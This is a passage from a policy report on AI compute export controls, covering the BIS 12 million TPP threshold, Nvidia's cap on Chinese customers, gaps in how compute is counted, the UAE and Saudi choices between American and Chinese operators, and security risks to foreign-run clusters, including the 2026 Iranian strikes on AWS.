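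The supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives suppliers a strong reason to refuse operators that keep poor records, even when BIS has no evidence against those operators.

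Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that this period ends on 17 February 2027 and notes that an operator must have received the licence by then, not just applied.

BIS imposed the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. American companies are exempt from that requirement only if the supplier files monthly reports, and WilmerHale notes that the 12 million TPP limit has no exception for data centres that American companies run.

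Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that need a licence, with an exception for companies the US government has approved in advance. Other law firms do not single out the UAE, perhaps because it belongs to a group of countries for which, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores older licence requirements.

The limit does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. Under this rule, a Chinese company would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor but not in Texas. The difference has some logic, because the American government can inspect a site in Texas and American courts have jurisdiction there. But BIS justifies the limit by how the computing power could help foreign armies and intelligence services, and a model trained in Texas would help them just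 as much.

Host governments had no part in choosing the 12 million TPP threshold, but BIS expects them to help enforce it. It has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. Malaysia quickly told its operators to comply.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

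Chip companies can impose their own caps by choosing whom to supply. In July 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. These changes limited how many companies could become operators with new Nvidia chips, whatever their host governments wanted.

On 3 November the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was also telling cloud companies to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that Nvidia introduced the condition over the summer, applied it worldwide and left existing cloud contracts alone. Its sales staff passed the instruction on by word of mouth.

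Nvidia has not confirmed or published the limit, so operators cannot check its definitions or appeal a decision. Operators that want Nvidia's next generation of chips also cannot safely ignore it. Nvidia has said publicly that American policy encourages cloud companies "to win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to turn some of that business away.

Nvidia's own limit did not satisfy the American government, which two weeks later set one that is much stricter for large operators. *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that the government's limit followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over reports that advanced chips had been entering China.

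Under a third BIS test, suppliers have needed a licence since 2023 for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS now says this has always covered a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such a company, meaning that the company uses more than half of the centre's computing power. The table shows all three tests applied to the cluster in H and to a much smaller one, assuming that the customer in each case is a Chinese developer, all customers pay the same price and neither operator has other sites.

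| Test | 30,000 of 100,000 H100s rented to the developer | All 700 H100s rented to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 million TPP | Licence needed, at about 475 million | No licence, at about 11 million |
| More than 50% of the data centre's compute | Not triggered, at 30% | Licence needed, at 100% |
| Nvidia's reported 49% | Within the limit | Over the limit |

The large cluster fails one of the three tests and passes the other two, and the small cluster gets the opposite result on each. Percentages measure how much an operator depends on Chinese customers, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power those customers receive, which is what matters for training a model.

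### Where the counting goes wrong

The November 2026 rule does not define the "significant volume" that obliges existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold, and Katten assume the same. The rule also does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. Export law normally applies when somebody ships or transfers an item, or changes its use. An operator that installed its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since has done none of these things. The only stated penalty is that it may "face future export restrictions", which is mainly a threat to operators that plan to buy more chips.

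It is unclear whether BIS will add together the computing power supplied under contracts with separate restricted customers. Its text is inconsistent, referring to "companies" from restricted countries in the summary but to "an entity" in the explanation that follows. Katten advise operators to track the total for each customer group, which suggests separate counting, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider the point unresolved.

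If BIS counts each customer separately, about 130 unrelated Chinese companies could fill the cluster in H, each renting up to 757 H100s, and the operator would need no licence. If BIS adds the customers together, the operator would need a licence as soon as it took on a second customer of that size.

Even a clear rule on adding customers together would miss a developer that splits its rentals among unconnected operators, because the threshold applies to what one data centre or a set of linked ones supplies. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five such operators, 3,500 in total, and each operator could truthfully report that it was under the limit. The developer could not easily combine the chips for one training run, because they would have to exchange data constantly over long distances, but it could use them to run finished models or many smaller experiments. BIS could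 find the total only if all five operators reported their customers to it.

The definition of linked sites could also cover more than BIS intended. Most cloud companies connect their data centres, and many can copy data or shift work between them. Holland & Knight describe linked sites as a single pool of resources, while National Law Review stresses that a digital connection is enough. If an operator rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Brazil, each site supplies about 8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence only if the two are linked. Morrison Foerster suggest operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. That would make the count easier to defend, but would also be an obvious way to stay under the threshold.

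TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. On a literal reading, a Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would exceed the limit, though it would use at most 240,000 chip-hours. A company that rented 700 for a year would stay below the limit but could use more than 6 million chip-hours, about 25 times as much computing. A limit on chip-hours would correct this, but operators would have to keep usage records that an inspector could check, whereas adding up TPP requires only a list of the allocated chips.

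Newer chips can also count for more in TPP than in the H100-equivalents that researchers use. National Law Review gives the B300 54,000 TPP, or 3.4 times an H100's rating. That figure is based on 4-bit calculations, which the B300 does especially fast. On Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, a B300 equals about 2.3 H100s, according to Nvidia's specifications. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would therefore be about 50 percent larger in the American government's count than in Epoch AI's. The gap matters most when a government uses a figure from one count to set a limit in the other.

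Under a percentage cap, an operator's share in a country can also change when its total fleet does, even if the number of chips there stays the same. Suppose the operator with a million H100-equivalents under the AI Diffusion Rule had 69,000 in H, or 6.9 percent of its fleet. If it retired 100,000 H100-equivalents of old chips in the United States, its share in H would rise to almost 7.7 percent. The rule prohibited installing or transferring more than the limit, so the retirement might not have been a violation, but the operator could have added nothing in H until its fleet grew again. The rule also counted chips by ownership, so an operator could perhaps have leased chips from an investment fund and left them out of its total.

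Press accounts differ on what Nvidia's 49 percent limit applies to. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a share of services, while TechRadar at one point describes it as a share of revenue. The difference could matter because Chinese customers, who have fewer alternatives, may well pay more than others. TechRadar reports that a rack of B300s costing about $600,000 elsewhere sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. If Chinese customers rented 40 percent of an operator's chips at a price 50 percent above everyone else's, they would supply half of its revenue, so the operator would comply with a 49 percent limit on services but exceed the same limit on revenue.

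In a shared building, the result of BIS's 50 percent test can depend on whether "data center" means the whole building or one tenant's part of it. The Malaysian company Speedmatrix, for example, rented halls from other data centre companies. If such a tenant occupied a tenth of a building and rented all its chips to a Chinese company, that company would use all of the tenant's compute but perhaps only a tenth of the building's. A supplier that sells only to the tenant would naturally look at the tenant's part, but a landlord would see a small customer in a large site.

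BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) sets an unrelated American cap, whose total no exporter can control. It allows shipments of certain chips to China and Macau only up to half the amount that goes to customers in the United States. If American customers bought less of an older chip, the amount China could buy would fall too, even if the risk in China had not changed.

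All of these counts also depend on which companies qualify as Chinese. The licence requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents, which a company can sometimes change by moving its head office to Singapore. The instructions on customer checks also cover direct or indirect ownership or control. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the limit "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight think this may widen the meaning of a parent company to include control without ownership. An operator could therefore record that a customer has a Chinese investor and still not know whether to count that customer as Chinese.

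Under the exception for recommendation systems, computing power that a restricted company uses only to rank or suggest products and content does not need a licence, provided the supplier reports it to BIS. The customer could quickly switch the same chips to training a language model, so the operator would have to monitor what the customer runs as well as how many chips it rents. Katten also found that the rule contradicts itself, because one passage exempts these systems while another gives operators that serve them 90 days before they need a licence.

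### Objections from companies and governments, and the replies

Chip makers objected to the AI Diffusion Rule mainly because it was broad. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, called it a "country-by-country quota system" for mainstream products, whatever their use or the size of the cluster. The exemption for small orders partly addresses this complaint, since few universities or hospitals would need 1,700 H100s in a year. It does not help a cloud company that wants to build an ordinary commercial data centre in Poland or India. The association represents companies that sell these chips, but it was right that the limits applied regardless of how buyers used them.

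Cloud companies warned that caps would send customers to China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that the United States should keep the rule's security conditions but remove its numerical limits, because countries unsure of their future supply would look elsewhere. China had few AI chips to export at the time. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that most would stay in China. Smith's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a government planning data centres for the next decade has to consider what Chinese companies will be able to sell during that time.

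Governments objected to their place in the ranking. The rule listed ten European Union members as close allies and left out the other seventeen, although all of them share a single market and much of their export law. The European Commission replied in January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland could still have received large American clusters, because approved operators could build there outside the national allocation, but Polish companies would have had to compete for the 50,000 chips within it. When BIS dropped the rule, it said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

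The November 2026 rule partly addresses that complaint by dropping the worldwide ranking, but it names five countries instead. Those countries have a better case than Poland for asking how to get off the list, because BIS says it will consider each country's export controls and cooperation when it reviews licences. BIS has not published a measure of diversion that would release a country from the requirement.

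China, the customers' home state, objected. According to Moroses, the Chinese government said the rule went against the consensus between the two countries' leaders. Asked earlier about Nvidia's limit, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called for fair and non-discriminatory treatment of companies from every country. China's own ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres weakens its complaint about discrimination, though that ban covers purchases made with Chinese public money, not what companies do abroad.

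Operators' most practical objection is that they lose customers. A cloud company in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was struggling to find enough international business outside the United States to meet Nvidia's limit. A large American cloud company can easily keep its Chinese share below half because it has customers in many countries, but a small Asian company that grew by serving Chinese developers may have to shrink. A limit on Chinese customers can therefore reduce the number of independent operators and leave a host country more dependent on the few that remain.

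Lawyers object most strongly to BIS's claim that the 2023 control always covered data centres that mainly served Chinese companies. If so, operators may have been breaking the law for three years while following BIS's own advice that renting out computing power was outside its regulations. BIS encourages these operators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's position contestable, and Katten advise companies to speak to a lawyer before reporting anything. BIS can reply that a control on chips "for" a Chinese company would mean little if the company could have someone else hold them. That is a sensible reason to change the rule, but a weaker reason to punish companies that relied on the earlier advice.

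BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the size of the threshold and the method of adding up sites. The deadline for existing data centres is 29 days after comments close. Unless BIS clarifies the rule quickly, many operators will have to apply for a licence or drop a customer before they know how to add up their sites.

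## Hosting American and Chinese operators at the same time

American chip rules can affect which countries' companies a host can attract. In October 2023 the large cloud data centres in Malaysia all belonged to Chinese companies. By August 2026 the country hosted both Amazon and Alibaba, and *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes hosting both as a way to keep an exit option. The November 2026 rule then began to favour the American side, a shift Malaysia's government had not chosen. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to shift towards American customers and towards operators without links to China.

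### Why a host might want both

The simplest reason for a country to host both American and Chinese operators is price. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) cites research showing that Chinese digital infrastructure tends to be cheaper, which matters most to poorer countries. The saving is less certain for AI clusters, because a Chinese operator may be buying the same American chips as other operators.

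A second supplier also gives the host more bargaining power. When only American companies offered cloud services worldwide, a government that blocked them would have left its own businesses without those services. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that Chinese competition made the threat to block a company useful, because a government could reject one country's providers and still use the other's.

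To test whether governments make such choices, the researchers counted the data centres of the three largest American and three largest Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They counted by availability zone, which is roughly one to three large linked data centres. They found 316 zones, 219 American and 97 Chinese, in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China. They then compared each place's mix of American and Chinese zones with its trade, its alliances and its military disputes since 1990.

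Countries that imported relatively more from the United States had more American zones, as a purely commercial explanation would predict. But security also mattered after the researchers accounted for trade. When two countries differed by a typical amount in their past conflict with the United States relative to China, the odds that a zone was American were about a third lower in the country with relatively more US conflict. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States, yet all its zones were American. This suggests that governments avoid companies whose home state threatens them. However, the evidence is a single snapshot of 37 places, and the effects were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other differences between countries.

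Heyes names five companies that can afford to build the largest sites outside state-owned systems: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alibaba. A host that turned Alibaba away could still make Amazon and Microsoft compete on price. But if the American government gave both companies the same order, the host could not avoid its effects by switching from one to the other.

The third reason to want both American and Chinese operators is insurance against an order of that kind. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a commentary on American policy by consensusdrift, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models. A foreign ministry or hospital that relied on them would have needed a replacement that day, and a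 Chinese operator running Chinese models could have offered one.

A Chinese operator gives the host much less protection against losing American chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed AI chips in every AI project for which they had hardware information. A Chinese operator that runs Nvidia chips also needs American spare parts and software. To be independent of the United States, the host would need a cluster of Chinese chips, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. A host that installed Ascend chips in case it lost access to American ones might therefore prompt the United States to cut it off.

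### Why each side might object

Suppose an American company runs the cluster in country H, and H invites a Chinese company to build another nearby. H has few technicians who can maintain such machines, so some will eventually leave one company for the other and take their knowledge of their former employer's layout and procedures with them. If both companies rent halls from the same local property company, its guards and electricians can enter both companies' halls. The two clusters may also send their traffic through the same local network, whose staff can see how much data each moves and when, even if they cannot read it.

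Separate buildings would deal with most of this, but the same officials would still oversee both companies. H's grid planners would know how fast each planned to grow, and its inspectors would see both sets of equipment. Either company could reasonably worry that an official had passed its plans to its rival, or that the rival's home state had pressed H for them.

The American government has acted on such worries before. In 2020 the State Department's Clean Network campaign labelled Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services unsafe, and the first Trump administration claimed that more than thirty countries and territories had joined. *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the fear of spying reasonable in China's case because Chinese law obliges providers to cooperate with the state. It argues that American providers differ because they protect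 their sales abroad by showing independence from their government. They do have that commercial motive, but they must still comply with American law.

Chinese operators have similar grounds for concern, although fewer of their objections are public. BIS officers joined the inspections of Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia, so a Chinese company with American chips there has to expect visits from US officials. An operator with Chinese chips would avoid some of that scrutiny, but H might still share information about the operator in return for better treatment from Washington.

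Data centre landlords may object to hosting American and Chinese operators together before either government does. A law firm warns in Mondaq (2026) that a data centre company outside the United States can be liable under American export law if restricted chips or sanctioned users are in its building, even if they came through a subtenant. A landlord with a large American tenant could decide that a Chinese tenant is not worth the legal risk.

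### How many countries host both

The only published count of countries hosting both American and Chinese operators is almost certainly too low. Richardson and colleagues found five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Their dataset ends in 2024 and leaves out many ordinary commercial sites. Singapore, Japan, Indonesia and Germany are not among the five, although Amazon and Alibaba both had cloud data centres in each of them by then. In the five countries counted, the American companies' projects were generally worth more than the Chinese companies' projects, except in Namibia, where they were worth the same.

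The two academic studies also disagree about Norway, where Lehdonvirta and colleagues found only American cloud companies. TikTok, which leases data centre space in the Norwegian town of Hamar, may explain the difference. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, is on Richardson and colleagues' list of operators. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted only companies that rent computing power to the public, so they would have left TikTok out.

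A later Oxford census, which covers more cloud companies, found 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies ran 87 of these AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Neither article gives the number of countries with both American and Chinese AI regions.

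A country that hosts both sides' ordinary cloud services may still depend on one side for AI. In the 775-project dataset, American companies had some role, often as chip supplier, in 93 percent of AI projects by value, compared with 0.3 percent for Chinese companies. Even allowing for the dataset's gaps, few hosts seem to have had a real choice between the two for a large AI cluster in 2024.

### How the United Arab Emirates chose the American side

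G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the Emirates' AI projects, once worked with both the United States and China. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. G42 used Huawei equipment, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance. American officials feared that the company could pass advanced technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. By February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese investments.

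That April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the conditions included that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies, and the American and Emirati governments both received security assurances. G42 gained access to Nvidia's advanced chips and OpenAI's models, but it now needed American permission to build what the Emirates regarded as their own infrastructure.

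The two governments went much further in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and they announced a 26-square-kilometre campus with up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. In return for advanced American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The Commerce Department said G42 would build the campus, American companies would operate the data centres, and the Emirates would tighten their rules against passing American technology to others.

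The governments published no chip quota, but Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth, or about 100,000, would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. On those figures, American companies would own four-fifths of the new computing power in the Emirates.

The first cluster on the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. The project is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI runs "in coordination with the US government" (Chatham House, *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their*, 2025). G42, a company under the Emirati national security adviser, will therefore control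 the buildings, while the American companies OpenAI and Oracle control what the machines do.

G42's November 2025 quota of 35,000 GB300 chips is about a third of one year's share under the reported agreement. By Epoch AI's multipliers, with 20 percent added for building losses, those chips would draw a little over 100 megawatts, about half the capacity of Stargate's first 200-megawatt stage. The remaining chips would have to come under later licences or be brought in by the American companies. According to Mondaq, the American agreements with the Gulf states included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. The full requirements are not public, so outsiders cannot check how strict they are or how well G42 complies.

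It is also unclear how widely the promise to cut AI ties with China applies within the country. Alibaba has had a cloud data centre in Dubai since 2016 and opened a second there in October 2025, five months after the agreement. The restrictions may apply only to G42, the new campus and the companies that receive American chips. If so, the Emirates exclude Chinese operators from advanced AI clusters but still host them in other data centres.

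Construction has moved more slowly than some officials suggested. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC said the buildings for the first 200 megawatts were standing (Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW*). The Emirati ambassador to Washington announced in May that the first chips had arrived. In June, officials promised a first phase of 500 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), although other accounts still put it at 200.

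By September the government was revising the whole plan after Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf. Sources told Reuters that the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported on 27 October that Stargate's progress was unclear and that everything beyond its one gigawatt was still only planned. The partnership has continued to grow despite this, and on 2 November G42, OpenAI and the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year agreement to use OpenAI's models in oil production and trading (UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026)).

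### Saudi Arabia kept both sides

Saudi Arabia is the best available comparison because it also agreed to buy American chips in May 2025 and has continued to host Chinese cloud companies. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in September 2023, and Google opened one in Dammam two months later. In November 2025, the kingdom's state-owned AI company, Humain, received the same quota of American chips as G42.

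This suggests that a country may not have to exclude Chinese operators to get advanced American chips. The American government may care more about the company that receives the chips than about other companies in the same country. Humain was only six months old and had few Chinese partnerships to end, whereas G42 had several. A host might therefore be able to keep one company free of Chinese ties and let others work with China.

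The Emirates got a much larger plan than Saudi Arabia, including the campus and Stargate. Distancing themselves further from China may have helped, but so may G42's seven-year head start over Humain, or the Emirates' promises to invest in the United States. With only two countries to compare and most of the terms secret, it is impossible to tell how much each factor mattered.

### Three arrangements compared

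| Arrangement | Espionage risk | Host's bargaining power | Exposure to a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side only | Fewer chances for the rival to spy, but the chosen side sees more | Strong before it commits, weaker afterwards | One government can stop nearly everything |
| Both sides, separate facilities | Two foreign governments have a way in; shared officials remain | Strong if each side could replace the other | Either can stop its part, and one may leave because of the other |
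| Limit on one side's share | Depends on how well the host separates the sites | Some, if other operators can fill the rest | The limit sets the largest share that side can withdraw |

A host that admits operators from only one country faces fewer foreign governments with a legal claim on companies there, but that country's government can reach a larger share of the host's computing power. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, applies to AI an older theory that whoever controls a hub in a global network can watch what passes through it and cut off its users. Adding a supplier from the other country limits how much either government can watch, but the host then has to guard against both. Huynh makes the same point about Malaysia, where keeping the option to switch suppliers also exposes data centres to both American and Chinese law.

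Suppose the American and Chinese sides each have a 2 percent chance of withdrawing from H in a given year, independently of each other. If American companies run all of H's compute, H has a 2 percent chance of losing everything. If they run 70 percent and Chinese companies run 30 percent in separate facilities, H has nearly a 4 percent chance of losing some compute, but only a 0.04 percent chance of losing it all. The average loss is 2 percent of H's compute per year in both cases, but hosting both sides makes losses about twice as frequent and usually smaller.

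Suppose hosting Chinese companies makes the American government more likely to order a withdrawal, raising the chance from 2 to 5 percent. H's average loss doubles to about 4 percent, though its chance of losing everything is still only 0.1 percent. Whether hosting both is worth it depends on what H needs in an emergency. If hospitals and ministries use a fifth of the compute and can move their work quickly, the remaining 30 percent could keep them running. But if their software works with only one side's systems, the second supplier would be of little use.

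These figures assume that the two sides make decisions independently of each other and use unrelated equipment. The second assumption would be false if the Chinese operators used American chips, because a broad American export ban could affect both clusters, though installed chips would keep working for a while.

A limit on the share of compute run by one country's operators works only if others can supply the rest. If H capped American operators at 70 percent and wanted to keep its existing American-run cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, other companies would have to run about 43,000 more. If they could supply only 10,000, the American cluster would have to shrink to about 23,000 to stay within the limit. H would then be less dependent on American companies mainly because it had less compute. It could avoid this by applying the limit only to new capacity, or by setting it as a target to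 reach over several years.

H could also limit the Chinese share to, for example, 10 percent. Chinese operators could then run about 11,000 H100-equivalents alongside the American cluster. That might be enough to support essential services in a crisis, and the American government might tolerate it more readily than an even split. But such a small share would add little to H's bargaining power, because the Chinese company could not replace the American one.

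### Whether exclusivity buys trust

At a technology conference in May 2026, Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, argued for choosing one side. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A supplier that believes this has less reason to fear that its technology will reach a rival, so it can offer more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that for a country far behind the leading AI developers, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

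The Emirates' experience supports this argument only in part. G42 said it had ended its Chinese investments by February 2024, but the Commerce Department did not approve its purchase of 35,000 chips until 21 months later, under a different president. In between, the Biden administration put the Emirates in the middle group of its chip rule, not among the close allies. The ambassador also cited $1 trillion already invested in the United States and $1.4 trillion more to come over the next decade. Few hosts could offer as much, so a poorer country that gave up Chinese operators should not expect the same return.

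Although the United States trusts the Emirates, they still need American licences or advance approval for advanced chips, and their agreements include reporting duties. Exclusivity made it easier for them to get permission.

A host with only one supplier may also find it hard to refuse later demands. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that others can disregard the rules of a country that has no computing power to fall back on. Suppose H required the American company to keep its staff and passwords in the country, and the company threatened to leave. H could insist if another operator were ready to expand, but otherwise it would have to drop the rule or lose the cluster.

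The Emirates have other ways to refuse. They control the land and much of the electricity that the American companies need, and according to The National, state-backed bodies can plan power stations and demand together, which competitors find hard to copy. Their investments in the United States also give them some influence there. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in a European alternative as well as Stargate UAE. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such advantages only once, because providers will then look elsewhere.

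A host that chooses one side gives up what the other side could have supplied. In 2025 Huawei could make few AI chips for export, so the Emirates could not have filled a 5-gigawatt campus from China and lost little by agreeing not to try. If Chinese companies can supply large clusters abroad by 2030, the Emirates will give up much more by keeping that agreement. By then they will also have trained their engineers and written their software for American systems.

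A host could make it easier to change its mind later without inviting a Chinese operator now. Brookings (2026) recommends that countries identify where they depend on others, diversify where they can, and require systems that let customers move their work. Portulans suggests that countries pool a small amount of computing power as a fallback. H could join such a pool and keep its most important public services ready to run there. The pool would not replace a cluster of 100,000 chips, but H could refuse an unreasonable demand from the American company without worrying that its hospitals might have to close.

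## Security risks of foreign-operated clusters and the effect of caps

A foreign company running a cluster fears that someone in the host country will steal its models or damage its machines. The host government fears that the company or its home state will use the cluster to spy or will switch it off from abroad, and that the cluster will attract an enemy's missiles. A cap that makes operators spread their chips over several countries lowers the risk of losing all the chips at once. It can also raise the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy of a model.

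### What the operator and its home state could lose

A leading model's weights are extremely expensive to produce but cheap to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner still has its own copy after a theft, so it may not notice. The thief can run the model without paying to train it, or retrain it to remove the owner's safety restrictions. If the thief works for a rival state, A's government also loses part of its country's technical lead.

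Some thefts are committed by insiders who already have access. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files on the company's AI chips and clusters while he was setting up a business in China. He worked in California, so keeping every cluster in the United States would not have stopped him. But a site abroad adds people whom the operator cannot vet as thoroughly, such as the property company's guards and electricians, and the host country's intelligence service could put pressure on any of them.

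The August 2026 Brookings paper sorts the risks that overseas AI data centres pose to the United States into four groups. The table applies these groups to H. The paper does not discuss caps, so the last column is an inference.

| Risk | What it could mean in H | If the company used four hosts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and sabotage | A spy copies the weights or tampers with the machines | More places to break into |
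| Jurisdiction | H orders the company to disclose data or change how it operates | More governments can give orders, each over a smaller site |
| Dependency | H uses the site to put pressure on A in a dispute | Each host has less to bargain with |
| Physical vulnerability | A drone or missile destroys the building | Losing everything is less likely, unless one war reaches all four |

Brookings also warns that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend such sites if too many of its training clusters ended up abroad. This is a scoping paper for a series due over the following nine months, and it does not measure the likelihood or severity of the risks. The project is funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres abroad. The paper concludes that none of the risks necessarily rules out foreign hosting, which is hard to dispute until someone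 has measured them.

### What the host could lose

A cluster that serves users in H processes whatever they type, which might include patients' symptoms, companies' plans and draft laws. Someone with administrator access could read this material unless the system prevents it. According to Heyes, governments require local data storage partly to keep data away from foreign courts and intelligence services. Local storage does little to protect the data from an operator that logs in from A.

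The operator could also shut out users in the host country through the control plane, and some governments suspect that the chips could be used to do the same. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches, a claim that few governments have the expertise to check.

A host country may not know what a foreign customer is doing on its territory. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland. Microsoft said it had not known what the unit kept there, and in September it disabled some of the unit's services. If Microsoft did not know, the Dutch and Irish governments had little chance of finding out from customs records or electricity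 data.

Hidden work of this kind could embarrass H or break its laws. In a war, it could also give an enemy a reason to attack H.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The most detailed account is the public incident log of AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

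Amazon's Emirati cloud region has three availability zones, which it keeps separate so that a failure in one should not stop the others. On the afternoon of 1 March, objects hit a data centre in one zone and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it. Amazon's main storage service kept working because it was designed to survive the loss of one zone. About 17 hours later, a second Emirati zone and one in Bahrain failed, and Amazon investigated both, starting the two investigations three minutes apart. With two of the three Emirati zones down, many attempts to store or retrieve data there failed.

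Amazon said drones had hit both Emirati facilities directly and a nearby strike had damaged the one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and power systems, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Brookings dates all the damage to 1 March, which is correct in US Pacific time, the time zone Amazon's log uses. The later two sites failed on the morning of 2 March in Gulf time, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* gives that date. Fortune (2026) reported that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

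On the first day Amazon expected to recover within hours, and on the second it expected to need at least a day. On 30 April it said that repairs in the Emirates and Bahrain would take several months and that it had suspended billing there. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in the Emirates that week. Bahrain had lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

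Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that on 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirati zone to be hit. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones but gave no date for reopening either region, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

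Iran claims to have done more damage since. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), the Revolutionary Guards said on 21 July that they had targeted the site with cruise missiles. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports the missile strike as fact, but w.media found no confirmation from Amazon. Amazon's September explanation mentions damage in March and April but no later attack.

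Iran's Fars News Agency said the March attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant to identify the role of such centres in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". According to Fortune, the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude models for some intelligence tasks. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not known whether the strikes affected any military work.

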